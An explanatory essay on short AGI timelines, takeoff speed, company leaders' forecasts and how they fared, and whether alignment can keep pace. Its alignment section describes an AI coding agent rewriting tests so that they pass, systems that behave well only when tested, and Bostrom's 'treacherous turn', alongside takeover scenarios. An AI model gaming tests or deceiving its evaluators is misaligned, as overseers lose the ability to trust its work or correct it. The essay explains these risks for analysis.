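# Short AGI timelines and the argument that a fast takeoff leaves too little time for alignment

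## The argument and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Leaders of the main AI companies have said that AI of roughly this kind is two or three years away, or less. Some researchers who take those dates seriously add a second forecast: AI able to do AI research will quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They also doubt that anyone will know by then how to make such a system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including where nobody can check its work. Researchers call this the problem of alignment. The argument runs:

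1. AI able to do AI research arrives within two or three years.
2. It then improves itself so fast that superintelligence follows within months to two years.
3. Making such systems reliably aligned takes longer than that.
4. Nobody slows development enough to make up the difference.

Therefore superintelligence arrives unaligned.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues make nearly the whole argument in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in November 2026. They expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, defined roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team in the world. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, arrives before 2028. They think companies are not on track to align a SAR. Their dates assume the fourth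 premise, that there will be no substantial deliberate slowdown, but they are asking for a pause, or at least "pacing", which means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up.

The premises amount to a comparison of times. Let *t* be the years until AI can do AI research, *s* the years from there to superintelligence, *d* any delay that companies or governments impose, and *a* the years that alignment still needs. The argument succeeds if *a* > *t* + *s* + *d*. If *t* is two and a half years, *s* is one and *d* is zero, an alignment effort that needs ten more years fails, while one that needs three finishes six months early. The comparison is crude because it counts a year of work during *s* the same as any other year. That year could be worth many ordinary years if trustworthy AI systems do the alignment research, or nothing if the systems are already misaligned, in which case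 the deadline for alignment is the end of *t*. Lifland and colleagues lean towards this earlier deadline because they think that letting a misaligned SAR improve itself would leave people in a very bad position.

The argument gives reason to think that nobody would have good grounds for expecting an unaligned superintelligence to behave acceptably. It does not rule out that one might happen to do so.

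### What an opponent has to deny

The philosopher David Chalmers thought numbered premises were useful because they show what an opponent must deny and what follows from denying it. In *The Singularity* (2010), he applied the method to an older, looser argument. Its premises are that before long there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, that soon after there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and that soon after that there will be superintelligence. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He also allowed for "defeaters", such as disasters, disinclination and active prevention. The 2026 argument shortens the centuries to years, assumes there is no active prevention, and adds a claim about alignment that Chalmers's conclusion did not depend on.

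Most positions in the present dispute reject one of the four premises. The best-known dissent about when AGI will arrive and what will follow is "AI as a normal technology", the view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan* presents it through a discussion of how quickly AI will progress and spread through society. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues against rapid self-improvement. It argues that intelligence is so many-sided that one missing insight could not plausibly take AI from below human level to far above it. This objection is weaker against the 2026 forecasts, which rely on AI speeding up ordinary research rather than on a single breakthrough.

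Other critics accept fast progress but think alignment research can keep up, especially if AI does much of it. Still others expect a slowdown or hope to bring one about. Two texts show why many find the argument's premise about a slowdown plausible. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies accelerating AI progress, compares political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, Tolkien's wise tree who needs a day to say hello. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that society at large will by default have no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

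Another reply questions whether the people announcing short timelines mean what they say, without disputing the argument's premises. Quartz observed that *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's long January 2026 essay on AI's dangers, also read as a positioning statement. Amodei asserts the short timeline without accepting the argument's conclusion, and in the essay he calls belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling. The philosopher Dan Williams is himself sceptical about how fast AI will advance, but in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) he rejects the comparison with charlatans because AI pioneers and forecasters with strong records, including people outside the companies, hold similar views. A seller's motive is a reason to discount the seller's word, but anyone who wants to show that the forecast is false still has to argue about the technology.

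Williams notes that each claim in the fast-transition view combines a direction with a speed and a scale. He thinks the best sceptical arguments apply only to the speed and the scale. In the comparison above, they imply larger values of *t* and *s*. This may defeat the argument that there is too little time for alignment, depending on how much larger the values are. A ten-year delay, for example, would do little to reassure someone who thinks alignment needs thirty years.

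### Date of arrival and speed of takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. How long it lasts is a separate question from when it starts, and people have defended every combination:

- **Soon and abrupt.** Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR in 2027 and give TED-AI about even odds of arriving before that year is out.
- **Soon and gradual.** In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that many at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest of the four cases. This was a preference more than a forecast.
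- **Late and gradual.** Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, expects AI to transform the world later this century, with many sectors of society adjusting together as it improves.
- **Late and abrupt.** Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. Once it existed, though, he thought the remaining steps might take only years.

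*Superintelligence FAQ* describes a scenario in which AI arrives late but abruptly. Computers are still less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065, and by 2066 they are far smarter than Einstein. The dates come from the history of computer Go, moved fifty years later. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and in March 2016 one beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. A single board game is weak evidence about intelligence in general, but it does show that rapid progress can come with little warning.

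Altman's preference puzzles many readers, since a late and gradual transition would seem safer still. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* agrees in principle, because the later path gives as much time during takeoff and more before it. The case for starting soon assumes that later AGI would bring a faster takeoff, since the world may by then have a large stock of computing power that the new systems can use at once (a "compute overhang"). Ajeya Cotra, writing at Planned Obsolescence, expects the opposite association, because people who believe in slow takeoff probably also have longer timelines to the first milestone. Timelines and takeoff speed are therefore distinct but related, and there is disagreement about whether later AGI goes with a faster or a slower takeoff.

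Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that a slower takeoff helps alignment in two ways. It allows far more high-quality work on the problem once advanced AI is visibly near, and it lets more of that work build on earlier results. They say a slow takeoff also makes it more likely that several developers reach advanced AI at about the same time, but they are unsure whether that is good on balance.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes three timelines: the time until a system has some capability, the time until it has some effect in the physical world, and the time until a point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These can be years apart. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI now expect AGI very soon but expect it to change the world very slowly. She therefore prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology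 once AI can do all of scientists' intellectual work. On the classic fast view, superhuman AI arrives within months and then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or days. On the view she calls slow, AI must first automate its physical supply chain, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. She thinks many sceptics expect no takeoff at all.

The choice of milestone matters as much as the predicted date. The first premise requires only AI that can do AI research, and such a system might be poor at much else. Company leaders usually talk about AGI, and definitions of that vary widely. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* uses a demanding definition, under which the AI must readily match human professionals at every cognitive task. Cotra finds that people with the shortest timelines tend to forecast a weaker form of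 AGI, which makes the takeoff they predict look longer than it would under a stricter definition.

### What alignment is, and why checking is hard

Suppose a company asks an AI coding agent to make a broken program pass its tests, and training has rewarded the agent whenever tests pass. The agent can repair the program or rewrite the tests so that they pass whatever the program does. Both earn the same reward, and cheating is often easier. If the agent cheats, it hasn't malfunctioned in the usual sense, because it learned to make tests pass, as training rewarded, rather than to produce the working software the company wanted.

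An engineer who reads the change will catch this one. But if the agent programs better than the engineer, and thousands of copies submit work faster than anyone can read it, the engineer has to rely on test results, user complaints and the agent's own explanations, all of which the agent can influence. Some clever work is still easy to check. For example, a computer can verify a proof that no human could have found. Nobody has a similar way to check that an agent will do what we intend in situations we have not thought of, because nobody can state that requirement precisely enough for a machine to check.

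Testing is also less reliable if a system can distinguish a test from real use, since it may then behave well only in the test. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates while it is weak and stops when it is strong. If taken to its limit, this worry would make good behaviour worthless as evidence about any AI, including harmless ones. How seriously to take it depends on what a given system can conceal and what researchers can learn by examining its internal workings.

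Bostrom also discussed a remedy, which Hogarth describes in *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*. Each machine in a chain is allowed to build only a slightly more intelligent successor, so that it can still test the successor's values. But each step takes time, and Bostrom thought the winning project in an arms race would be unlikely to take such care. The premises about alignment and slowing down therefore depend on each other, because an alignment method may work only if development is slow enough.

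### Where the argument comes from

The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism behind a fast takeoff in a 1959 lecture at IBM. In a passage that Stafforini quotes, he predicted an "explosion" once people put a good enough machine to work designing a better one. He said the result might be utopia or human extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people.

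Good's better-known version came six years later. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This is the core of what researchers now call recursive self-improvement, where AI does the research that produces better AI, and the better AI then does that research faster. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The writer Vernor Vinge includes this proviso in *Technological Singularity*, but Chalmers's quotation stops just before it. Good's abstract for *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens by asserting that human survival depends on building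 one early. He thought it more probable than not that one would be built within the twentieth century.

Good gave a reason to expect an intelligence explosion but no way to tell how fast it would be. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated its speed in 2008, mostly on the blog Overcoming Bias. The mathematician Häggström (2013) describes the disputed scenario as a spiral that lasts perhaps weeks or even hours and ends with an AI able to take over the world.

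Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who developed the computer mouse. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson concludes in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) that a few key insights are rarely enough, because tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

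Yudkowsky answered that all earlier progress had barely changed the thing doing the improving. Evolution built brains and brains built science, but science has hardly altered the brain. An AI that rewrites itself has no such fixed part. He compared it to a wheelbarrow whose speed is proportional to the distance it has already travelled, so that distance grows exponentially instead of linearly. He expected progress to be either flat, if the AI is too weak to improve itself much, or explosive, which he called "FOOM". Hanson replied that being able to change oneself does not bring the wisdom to do so usefully. He added that the arrival of farming and of industry, two of history's great jumps in growth, did not fit Yudkowsky's scheme. Neither man was picturing a present-day AI company. One that runs thousands of AI researchers might supply its own small insights, which weakens the analogy with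 Engelbart's team, but it would still have to show that those researchers produce good insights.

The dispute over motives has a precedent in 2008, when Yudkowsky wrote that venture capitalists have a motive to exaggerate. He said he would be suspicious of a firm that both claimed world-changing self-improvement and talked about discounted future cash flows.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave a formula for the speed of a takeoff. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's summary for a reading group, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power (the effort put into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of turning that effort into improvement). Bostrom expected effort to rise as human-level AI attracted money and then began to contribute work of its own, and difficulty to hold steady or fall. Past a point he named "crossover",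 the system does most of the work of improving itself, so its gains in intelligence help it make further gains.

Bostrom sorted takeoffs into slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days), because the time available determines which responses are feasible. He judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely. In the 2026 debate, "fast" refers to takeoffs lasting months to about two years, which Bostrom would have called moderate.

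Grace did not think the argument held, and she saw the problem in the period before crossover, the point at which AI does most of its own development. In her example, Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches. If searching becomes 10% faster, they save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback this weak takes a very long time to matter. Bostrom's reasoning therefore depends on either explosive growth before crossover or a short path to it, and Grace found his case for both too qualitative.

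In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to build superintelligence, counting only the interests of people who already exist, all of whom will otherwise eventually die. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

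## What AI company leaders have predicted, and how the predictions fared

AI company leaders have publicly predicted dates for human-level AI since at least 2023, and several of those dates have passed. The predictions are hard to compare because the leaders mean different things by AGI.

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI". In March 2025, Anthropic advised the US government to expect powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The company meant a system that matches or exceeds the intellect of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can use any software a person can, and can work on its own for days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* casts doubt on the forecast, and its author knew of no other AI company with an official date.

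Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, defines AGI more strictly. His definition requires every cognitive capability that people have, up to the creativity of great scientists and artists, as Kahn reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026). Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, requires only that a machine can do the kinds of cognitive task people can typically do. Legg gives even odds of AGI by 2028, and Hassabis by 2030. Because Hassabis's definition is harder to meet, the two may expect much the same course of events.

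Longterm Wiki reproduces OpenAI's long-standing definition of AGI as a highly autonomous system that does better than humans at most economically valuable work. In August 2025, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". A year later, in interviews for Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026), he said that by the end of 2026 OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, thought the company was 80% of the way there.

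Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, predicts AI "smarter than" any human but rarely specifies what it will be smarter at. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts about that year, finds that the term "AGI" is becoming less useful and urges forecasters to state specifically what they expect to observe.

OpenAI has also set two narrower goals, which bear more directly on whether AI will soon do AI research. The first is an "automated research intern," which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The next is an automated AI researcher, which Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

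| Date | Speaker | Predicted capability | Expected arrival | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2023 | Amodei | A model that seems like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Two or three years | Arguably met, but he named no test |
| Oct 2023 | Legg | A machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | Even odds by 2028 | Not yet due |
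| Mar 2024 | Musk | AI smarter than any single human | 2025 | Missed |
| Sept 2024 | Altman | Superintelligence | Possibly "a few thousand days" | Not yet due: 3,000 days end in December 2032 |
| Jan 2025 | Altman | First AI agents "join the workforce" | Possibly 2025 | Too vague to score cleanly |
| Mar 2025 | Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | Three to six months | Missed for the software industry |
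| Mar 2025 | Anthropic | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Now due |
| June 2025 | Altman | Systems that can figure out novel insights | Likely 2026 | Met |
| June 2025 | Altman | Robots that can do tasks in the real world | Possibly 2027 | Not yet due |
| Oct 2025 | OpenAI | Automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Oct 2025 | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due |
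| Oct 2025 | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist | Superintelligence | Possibly less than a decade | Not yet due |
| Jan 2026 | Amodei | Models do most or all of software engineers' work end to end | Possibly six to 12 months | Now due |
| Jan 2026 | Amodei | AI better than humans at everything | Perhaps one to two years, maybe a little longer | Not yet due |
| Jan 2026 | Hassabis | Every human cognitive capability | Even odds by 2030 | Not yet due |
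| Aug 2026 | Altman | An internal system he would call AGI | End of 2026 | Due within weeks, with Altman as judge |

On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2023, Amodei gave "two or three years" as his forecast for a model that could hold up its end of a conversation. He treated AI that could take over most AI research as a separate threshold. People often quote the remark as a forecast of AGI, but he did not make that claim, so it is a mistake to count it as a failed AGI forecast.

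### Why the leaders expect AGI soon

Amodei and Hassabis gave their reasons in a discussion at Davos in January 2026, which the World Economic Forum later released as a podcast. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, reminded Amodei of his prediction that by 2026 or 2027 a model would do everything a human can, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. He replied that he did not think the prediction would be far off.

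His main reason was the loop of recursive self-improvement, starting with models that are good at coding and AI research. He said some of his engineers had stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. He added that AI cannot speed up some parts of the loop, such as chip manufacturing and model training. He could easily see the process taking a few years but found it very hard to see how it could take longer.

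Amodei also extrapolates from past progress. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from the same month, he argues that AI has improved steadily for a decade as companies have added computing power and training. If that continues, he expects AI to be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. He thought powerful AI might be as little as one to two years away but could also be considerably further out. This reason is partly independent of the loop, because the trend could continue without it, though a working loop would make progress faster than the trend suggests.

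Altman had made a similar case in June 2025 in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he said AI tools were already helping to build better AI and called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He pointed out that progress would look very different if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month, but this leaves open whether they can.

Hassabis accepted that coding and mathematics would be easier to automate, partly because a computer can verify the output. In natural science, someone may have to run an experiment to find out whether a predicted compound works, which takes time. He also thought AI might be missing one or two ingredients. It could solve existing problems, but coming up with the question or the theory in the first place was much harder. In a later talk that Kahn reported, he listed gaps in learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory,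 and reasoning and planning.

Hassabis was also unsure whether the loop could close without people in it, and said that in some fields this might require AGI. If so, the closed loop cannot produce the first AGI, although it could still speed up progress afterwards. Amodei thought he and Hassabis disagreed about dates because they differed on how fast the loop would close on coding.

By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, far more than almost anyone had expected. Most were questions that people had already posed, in a field where answers are unusually easy to check. These results are strong evidence that AI can have new ideas while solving a problem, but weaker evidence that it can choose which problems matter.

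Both men wanted more time than they expected to have. Hassabis thought a pace slightly slower than even his own forecast might be good for society but would require coordination. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline, but argued that his company could not simply slow down while geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology. He wanted the United States to stop selling them chips. Neither man claimed that the safety work would be finished by the dates they had given. Hassabis called the technical problem very tractable "if we have the time and space", and Amodei said people could address the danger by working together but might not if they raced.

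### Predictions that have come due

Amodei's best-known failed prediction came in March 2025, when he said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. By September, AI was writing far less than 90% of code across the software industry. *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (Intelligibberish, 2026) and *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), from two sites that grade public forecasts, both mark the prediction as failed.

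Amodei replied in October 2025 that the figure was already true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. By his account, the prediction came true roughly on time at the companies that had adopted AI most eagerly. But he had not originally limited it to those companies, and he is better placed to know about Anthropic than about the average software company.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to how much faster people work. Suppose an engineer spends 30% of the day writing code, and AI takes over all of that instantly. The engineer can then do about 1.4 times as much work (1/0.7), because the other 70%, which includes deciding what to build, checking it and waiting for results, takes as long as before. A prediction about code could therefore come true in full without the loop speeding up much.

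His January 2026 prediction was more relevant because it covered a software engineer's whole job. According to Kahn's Davos report, Amodei told an audience that models would replace the work of all software developers within a year. In the exchange with Hassabis, he said only that the industry "might" be six to 12 months from models doing "most, maybe all" of that work. The 12 months end in January 2027. OpenAI's September figures suggest that models had not yet taken over its own researchers' work. Over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

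Whether Altman's prediction about agents came true depends on what he meant by "join the workforce." In a January 2025 post quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that the first agents might do so that year, and AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss. Yet Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025, as Lifland and Kokotajlo note in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). General-purpose agents, which were supposed to book trips and order food, struggled to find users.

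OpenAI had stated its research-intern goal more precisely, and on 6 September 2026 it announced that it had reached the goal. Altman repeated the claim at a company event later that month (Constantin, *'We now have an AI research intern'*, 2026). Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set and defined the goal, measured its own progress and published the result. The definition allows for human direction, so the frequent interventions do not count against OpenAI's claim. But the definition also mentions tasks of a few days, and the intervention figure covers only tasks of a day or less. OpenAI probably met its own modest definition of the goal. An automated researcher would be a much larger step, because high-level planning was still a minimal share of the work done by the company's agents.

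Some of Altman's other statements are impossible to score. In June 2025 he wrote that the takeoff had started. In July 2026 he said "We're now, like, in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In December he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026). These statements are consistent only if the singularity is a gradual process with no definite beginning, which is roughly how he described it in 2025, and in that case no observation could show that he had the date wrong. He also described OpenAI's next models as the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), and that claim is impossible to score too.

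By late 2026, though, Altman was less inclined to treat speed as good news. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted AI companies to agree on such limits and to require safeguards before each step up. On the December podcast, Altman said he could not make a confident prediction about 2029, and that his confidence that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people was "not super-high". Pachocki had written in September that he thought keeping people involved in the process of improvement was harder than "getting there", which he did not consider the core challenge of automating AI research.

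Musk has the worst record of the group. His forecast of AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 was wrong, and Intelligibberish notes that he has predicted AGI within the next year for several years running. At Davos in January 2026, his new date was the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest. A forecast postponed by a year every year will eventually come true if AGI arrives at all, so a future success would be little evidence of good judgement.

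### How other forecasters compared

The leaders' reliability should be judged by comparing their record, including the missed deadlines, with other people's predictions. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd checked predictions by AI company leaders, AI researchers, the general public, superforecasters (people with exceptional records at predicting geopolitical events) and himself against about 18 months of progress. Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

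Many of the forecasts come from a panel that Todd joined in August 2025. The benchmarks include FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, which tests programming. He also used time horizons from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, here 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

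| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most of the panel | 40% at end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026, well above the average | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: three hours by end of 2026; Todd: six hours | Three hours by April 2026 |
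| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that AI assists | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054; Todd: 7% chance by December 2027 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

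Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders mostly predicted advances a little too early. Todd's rule of thumb is that if a leader said something would happen in six months, it happened in six to 18 months.

The most striking result came in mathematics in September 2026, when OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025)* reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of these problems by 2040. A success in 2026 is consistent with that forecast, but it suggests that the experts expected the event much too late. Most of the panel's forecasts were also far more conservative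 than lab leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence.

Revenue is another kind of good evidence, because customers do not pay for benchmark scores. Amodei said at Davos that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year to $10 billion in 2025, and that it would be crazy if the curve continued. At that rate, revenue would have been a little over $50 billion by September 2026. Todd puts annualised revenue that month at around $65 billion.

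Todd blames two errors for his low forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast trend and the older one. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. When a score is low, it tends to grow by a constant factor in a given time, so going from 2% to 4% takes about as long as going from 10% to 20%. A score that starts at 2% and doubles five times reaches 64%, which can look like a sudden leap to anyone counting percentage points.

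The scorecard does not show that company leaders' predictions are reliable in general. Three of its questions concern mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and training works best. Hassabis had said at Davos that these fields were the easiest to automate. The forecasts about jobs and economic growth, which depend on how quickly the rest of the world changes, held up well. A forecaster could have been badly wrong about FrontierMath but right about how soon most people would notice a difference in their work.

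The outcomes of the seven questions also share a cause. AI capabilities began improving faster in 2024 and kept up that pace, so anyone who expected a slowdown forecast too low on nearly every question. The scorecard is therefore closer to one test than to seven, and it covers only 18 months. If progress had returned to its earlier pace, the cautious forecasters would have looked accurate for much the same reason.

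Not everyone underestimated progress in 2025, either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a separate survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% by the end of the year, close to the actual result of 40.7%. Respondents were also close on most other benchmarks, although they were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking ability. Lifland and Kokotajlo add that respondents expected 88% on a well-known software-engineering benchmark, where the result was 81%, and underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. The claim that "almost everyone underestimated it" is therefore much more accurate for 2026 than for 2025, and more accurate for some groups than others.

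Leaders seldom give a probability and a date for a specific benchmark score, so their measured accuracy depends on how a scorer interprets looser statements. AI Forecast Ledger, which marks each prediction as right or wrong at its deadline, found in August 2026 that only one of five settled forecasts had come true. Todd instead looks at how late the predicted events were. A forecast that comes true four months late is wrong by the ledger's standard but does well by Todd's measure, which is more useful for estimating when AGI will arrive. But one of the ledger's five forecasts, Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, is already years late, and Todd's window is too short to catch errors that large.

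Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even accurate benchmark forecasts can mislead. He compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on tasks that OpenAI and Google staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied.

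Part of this gap may arise because benchmark tasks have to be self-contained, whereas handling a researcher's request often depends on knowing the company's code and aims that nobody has written down. AI that does AI research has to handle such requests. Naam's comparison therefore weakens the case for predicting from benchmark scores when such AI will arrive, even if both sets of measurements are right.

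Todd's rule about delays matters a great deal for longer forecasts. In January 2026, Amodei thought AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years. If events happen up to a year later than leaders predict, regardless of how far ahead the prediction is, this would happen between January 2027 and January 2029. If delays grow in proportion, and events can take up to three times as long as predicted, the range extends to January 2032, giving alignment researchers up to three more years. It isn't yet possible to tell from the scorecard which pattern is right, because it covers 18 months and only short-range predictions have come due.

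### How closely events have followed AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the most detailed forecast that can already be partly checked. It describes AI progress from 2025 onwards, with AI fully automating coding and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. Because the scenario contains many numerical predictions, the AI Futures Project can calculate how fast events have moved compared with it. A pace of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast.

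In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. They raised this to about 75% in July after more data came in. Todd gives 70–90%, linking to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update (2026)*, and considers AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts he examined. Lifland and Kokotajlo are grading their own work, but they have published the individual predictions and outcomes in a spreadsheet that others can check.

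The average conceals large differences:

- **Revenue ran ahead.** The scenario had the leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, well below Anthropic's $65 billion.
- **One coding benchmark fell far behind.** AI 2027 predicted a rise from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- **Time horizons were on schedule or slow, depending on which curve counts.** Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the authors' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they originally displayed, which contained an error.
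- **AI's contribution to AI research was behind.** The authors lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of that year was about what they had originally assumed for the scenario's start.

The last of these matters most for a fast takeoff, because the scenario's rapid second half depends on AI accelerating its own development. High revenue can pay for more computing power, but it does not show that this acceleration has begun.

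The authors calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and research staff to push this back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At 75%, the calculation without that adjustment gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. All these dates assume that the second half of the scenario stretches by the same factor as the first. If AI speeds up research less than the scenario supposed, the takeoff could take much longer, while a larger speedup could make up for the late start.

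## Why some forecasters expect a rapid transition

The second half of AI 2027 is driven by a feedback loop in AI research. Researchers think of ways to improve AI, run experiments to find out which ones work, and turn the successes into better algorithms, which make better AI. Once AI can do this research, the loop becomes recursive self-improvement, because a better AI is also a better researcher. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for the case where this loop keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Software here means everything except raw computing power, including algorithms, training data and the tools built around a model. Chips take a long time to design and manufacture, but a better algorithm can run on the chips a company already owns.

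Ideas also get harder to find, which works against the loop. AI companies, for example, have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes these as easy gains that can be made only once. Bostrom described the same contest in 2014 as one between effort and difficulty, and Grace objected that his case was too qualitative. Later researchers adapted a standard model from growth economics, in which the outcome depends on a single number, *r*.

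### The returns to research

Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling *A* lets the same chips do twice as much research. Suppose *A* grows as cumulative research effort to the power *r*, so *A* doubles *r* times each time the total effort doubles. Suppose also that AI does all the research, so effort per month is proportional to *A*.

Going from *A* to 2*A* takes an amount of effort proportional to *A*^(1/*r*), and the AI researchers supply effort at a rate proportional to *A*. The time needed is therefore proportional to *A*^(1/*r* − 1), and each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If the first doubling takes three months, the next nine go like this:

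| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 4 days | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1 month | 19 months |
| 1 | 1 | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 3.6 years | 13 years |

Ten doublings multiply *A* by about 1,000. When *r* is above 1, the formula makes *A* infinite in a finite time, which cannot happen because software has limits. The formula is useful only until those limits matter.

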